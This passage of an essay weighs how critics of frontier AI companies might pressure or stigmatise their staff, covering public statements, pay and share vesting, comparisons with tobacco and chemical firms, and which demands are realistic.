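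The post *Please don’t criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* asks members of the effective altruism movement (EAs) not to judge individuals who do safety work at AI companies. EAs try to do as much good as they can, and many of them worry about AI. The post argues that outsiders rarely know why someone took a job, people dislike unsolicited advice, and nobody knows which approach to safety will work, so personal attacks needlessly divide people who want the same thing.

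Most of the replies disagreed. One reader noted that the same reasoning would protect people in cigarette advertising. Others said that a company can call a job "safety" when its main purpose is to make the product sell, and that keeping quiet denies people the chance to hear the objection and answer it. But several of these critics wanted people to raise the subject politely and in private. They were defending frank disapproval between acquaintances rather than the public ostracism that Miller wants.

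### Staying and speaking out

In 2025 two critics of AI companies proposed a compromise. They said that people who join an AI company to make it safer, but would prefer an international ban on AGI, should say so in public and press their employer to promise not to punish staff for doing so. They wanted everyone else to admire those who speak out and to suspect the motives of those who join and stay silent.

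The two critics argued that a ban requires many people to know that many others would support it. Politicians who hear that experts fear extinction may also ask whether the experts want to stop. The critics added that an employee who calls for a ban is not being disloyal, since the ban would bind her company's rivals too.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that a ban was politically unrealistic. The researcher added that public statements might lead senior managers to see safety researchers as troublemakers, who would then lose influence they could use for something achievable. The researcher thought it would be better to circulate a memo inside the company, and expected that no more than 50 employees would ever publicly ask governments to shut down all the companies, including their own.

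The success of *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 doesn't refute this prediction, because the letter did not call for a ban. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which suggests that staff can make a moderate public statement without losing influence.

People also differed on how risky it was to speak. An Anthropic employee said that colleagues did not seem to mind frequent remarks about how reckless AI development was, but did not expect the same elsewhere. A former OpenAI employee remembered being afraid to speak publicly, even when leaving the company would have been no great loss. That fear persisted without any clear threat, so a written promise from the employer might help. The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 presumably made such a promise harder to believe.

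The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried something close to this compromise when he went to work on Claude's character at Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and wrote that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with current knowledge. He worried that his move would signal too much approval of the company, that shares and colleagues could distort his views, and that too many of the people who work on safety were going to Anthropic.

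Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wished. Few applicants are well enough known to negotiate such terms, so critics who want more staff to speak might ask companies to offer the same terms to everyone.

One commenter feared that suspicion of people who stay silent would eventually push researchers into making statements more extreme than their real opinions, which would make those statements less informative. AI researchers could then find it as hard to voice nuanced opinions as many scientists in Nature's polls on animal experiments did.

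### How AI companies differ from earlier targets

The tobacco companies spent decades denying that their products were dangerous, while many people in AI say openly that theirs might be. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Workers should be less likely to close ranks when they think their critics have a point. But campaigners also gain less by publicising the danger, because staff have already found ways to live with it. One reader of the post about selling out described an Anthropic developer who put the chance of doom at 50%, worked on making models more capable, and did not seem to have thought much about safety.

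High pay mostly protects the companies from losing staff to stigma. In the wage model, a researcher who earns $1 million and could earn $300,000 elsewhere will stay unless avoiding the moral and social burden of the job is worth more than $700,000 a year to her. If she will also receive $2 million in shares in two months, it makes financial sense to put up with a great deal until then. Coxon left two months before his shares vested (became his to keep), but campaigners can't expect many people to do that. Once the shares have vested, high pay makes it easier to leave, because a rich employee can afford to resign. The same appeal might therefore get a much better response after a company sells shares to the public.

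AI companies depend on a small number of specialists, whereas Dow could find other chemists. This gives critics of AI companies an advantage that critics of Dow did not have, but it also means that a company can lose most of its influential internal critics if only a few people resign.

Competition between AI companies can weaken or strengthen the effect of stigma. Staff who leave one company can join another, as Coxon did at first, so AI development may hardly slow down. But Karnofsky argues that a company with a responsible reputation finds it easier to recruit, which puts pressure on its rivals to improve. That pressure disappears if critics condemn all the companies equally, because no company can then attract staff by behaving better.

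The least precedented difference between AI companies and other condemned industries is that AI does a growing share of the research. Benton writes that the companies are trying to build systems that improve themselves. As AI takes over more of the work, a company will need fewer people and lose less when they resign, so researchers' bargaining power may not last. Anyone who intends to use it has a reason to do so soon. Fewer employees would also mean fewer potential witnesses, which makes it more important to have insiders who are willing to report what they see.

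### Targets and demands

A critic of AI has to decide whom to condemn as well as what to ask for. The evidence differs for each target.

| Target | Reason to expect a useful response | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Philip Morris's managers discussed leaving tobacco, and staff can hold an employer to its own promises | Shell's managers kept their strategy when staff did this |
| Its leaders | Journalists at the South Korean broadcaster could blame managers and openly sided with the public | Danske's advisers also blamed their leaders, but carried on as before |
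| Capability researchers | Their skills are scarce, and many people refuse work they think is harmful | Those who mind the work least may replace them |
| All staff | Applicants who want a respectable job may stay away | It drives out safety staff too, and people may unite when critics condemn the whole group |

The made-up example about resignations supports Habryka's narrower target. If only the worried capability researchers leave, the dangerous system still takes about 11 months, and the companies do 11 months of safety work instead of 8.3. In practice, capability and safety work overlap, and safety staff may feel condemned too.

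In So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares directs his criticism at the company and its leaders. He is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has a greater duty to "change the circumstances" that make it seem necessary. An Anthropic employee could agree with all of this and keep her job, since Soares appeals to beliefs that the company's leaders have expressed.

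Companies agree most readily to requests that are specific and cheap to meet. Karnofsky described how animal-welfare campaigners, funded by his former employer, Open Philanthropy, asked food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. A company might promise this after ten protesters turned up, and he guessed that about half of the promises, or perhaps more, had been kept. AI companies might give outside evaluators more access under similar pressure, as OpenAI said it would in September 2026. Protests are much less likely to make them stop building frontier models.

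Staff can resign, speak publicly or support regulation. The evidence on resignations comes mainly from the laboratory markets and police records. Some people will give up money to avoid harmful work, but public condemnation has seldom made a whole workforce quit. People who leave can become useful witnesses, as Wigand did, so calls to quit make more sense when critics also help them find work and legal protection.

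If Wigand's case is typical, fear of their employer keeps dissenters silent more than loyalty does. Pressing employers and legislators to protect dissenters therefore seems more promising than pressing dissenters to speak.

Supporting regulation is the least demanding option for staff, and it addresses their main excuse, that a rival would carry on if their own company stopped. Benton adds that companies could currently be breaking competition law if they agreed among themselves to slow down, so they need the government's help. Yet most employees did not sign even the mild request in *Pacing the Frontier*. Staff can also support regulation in general while opposing every particular bill, so critics would learn more by asking them which bills they support.
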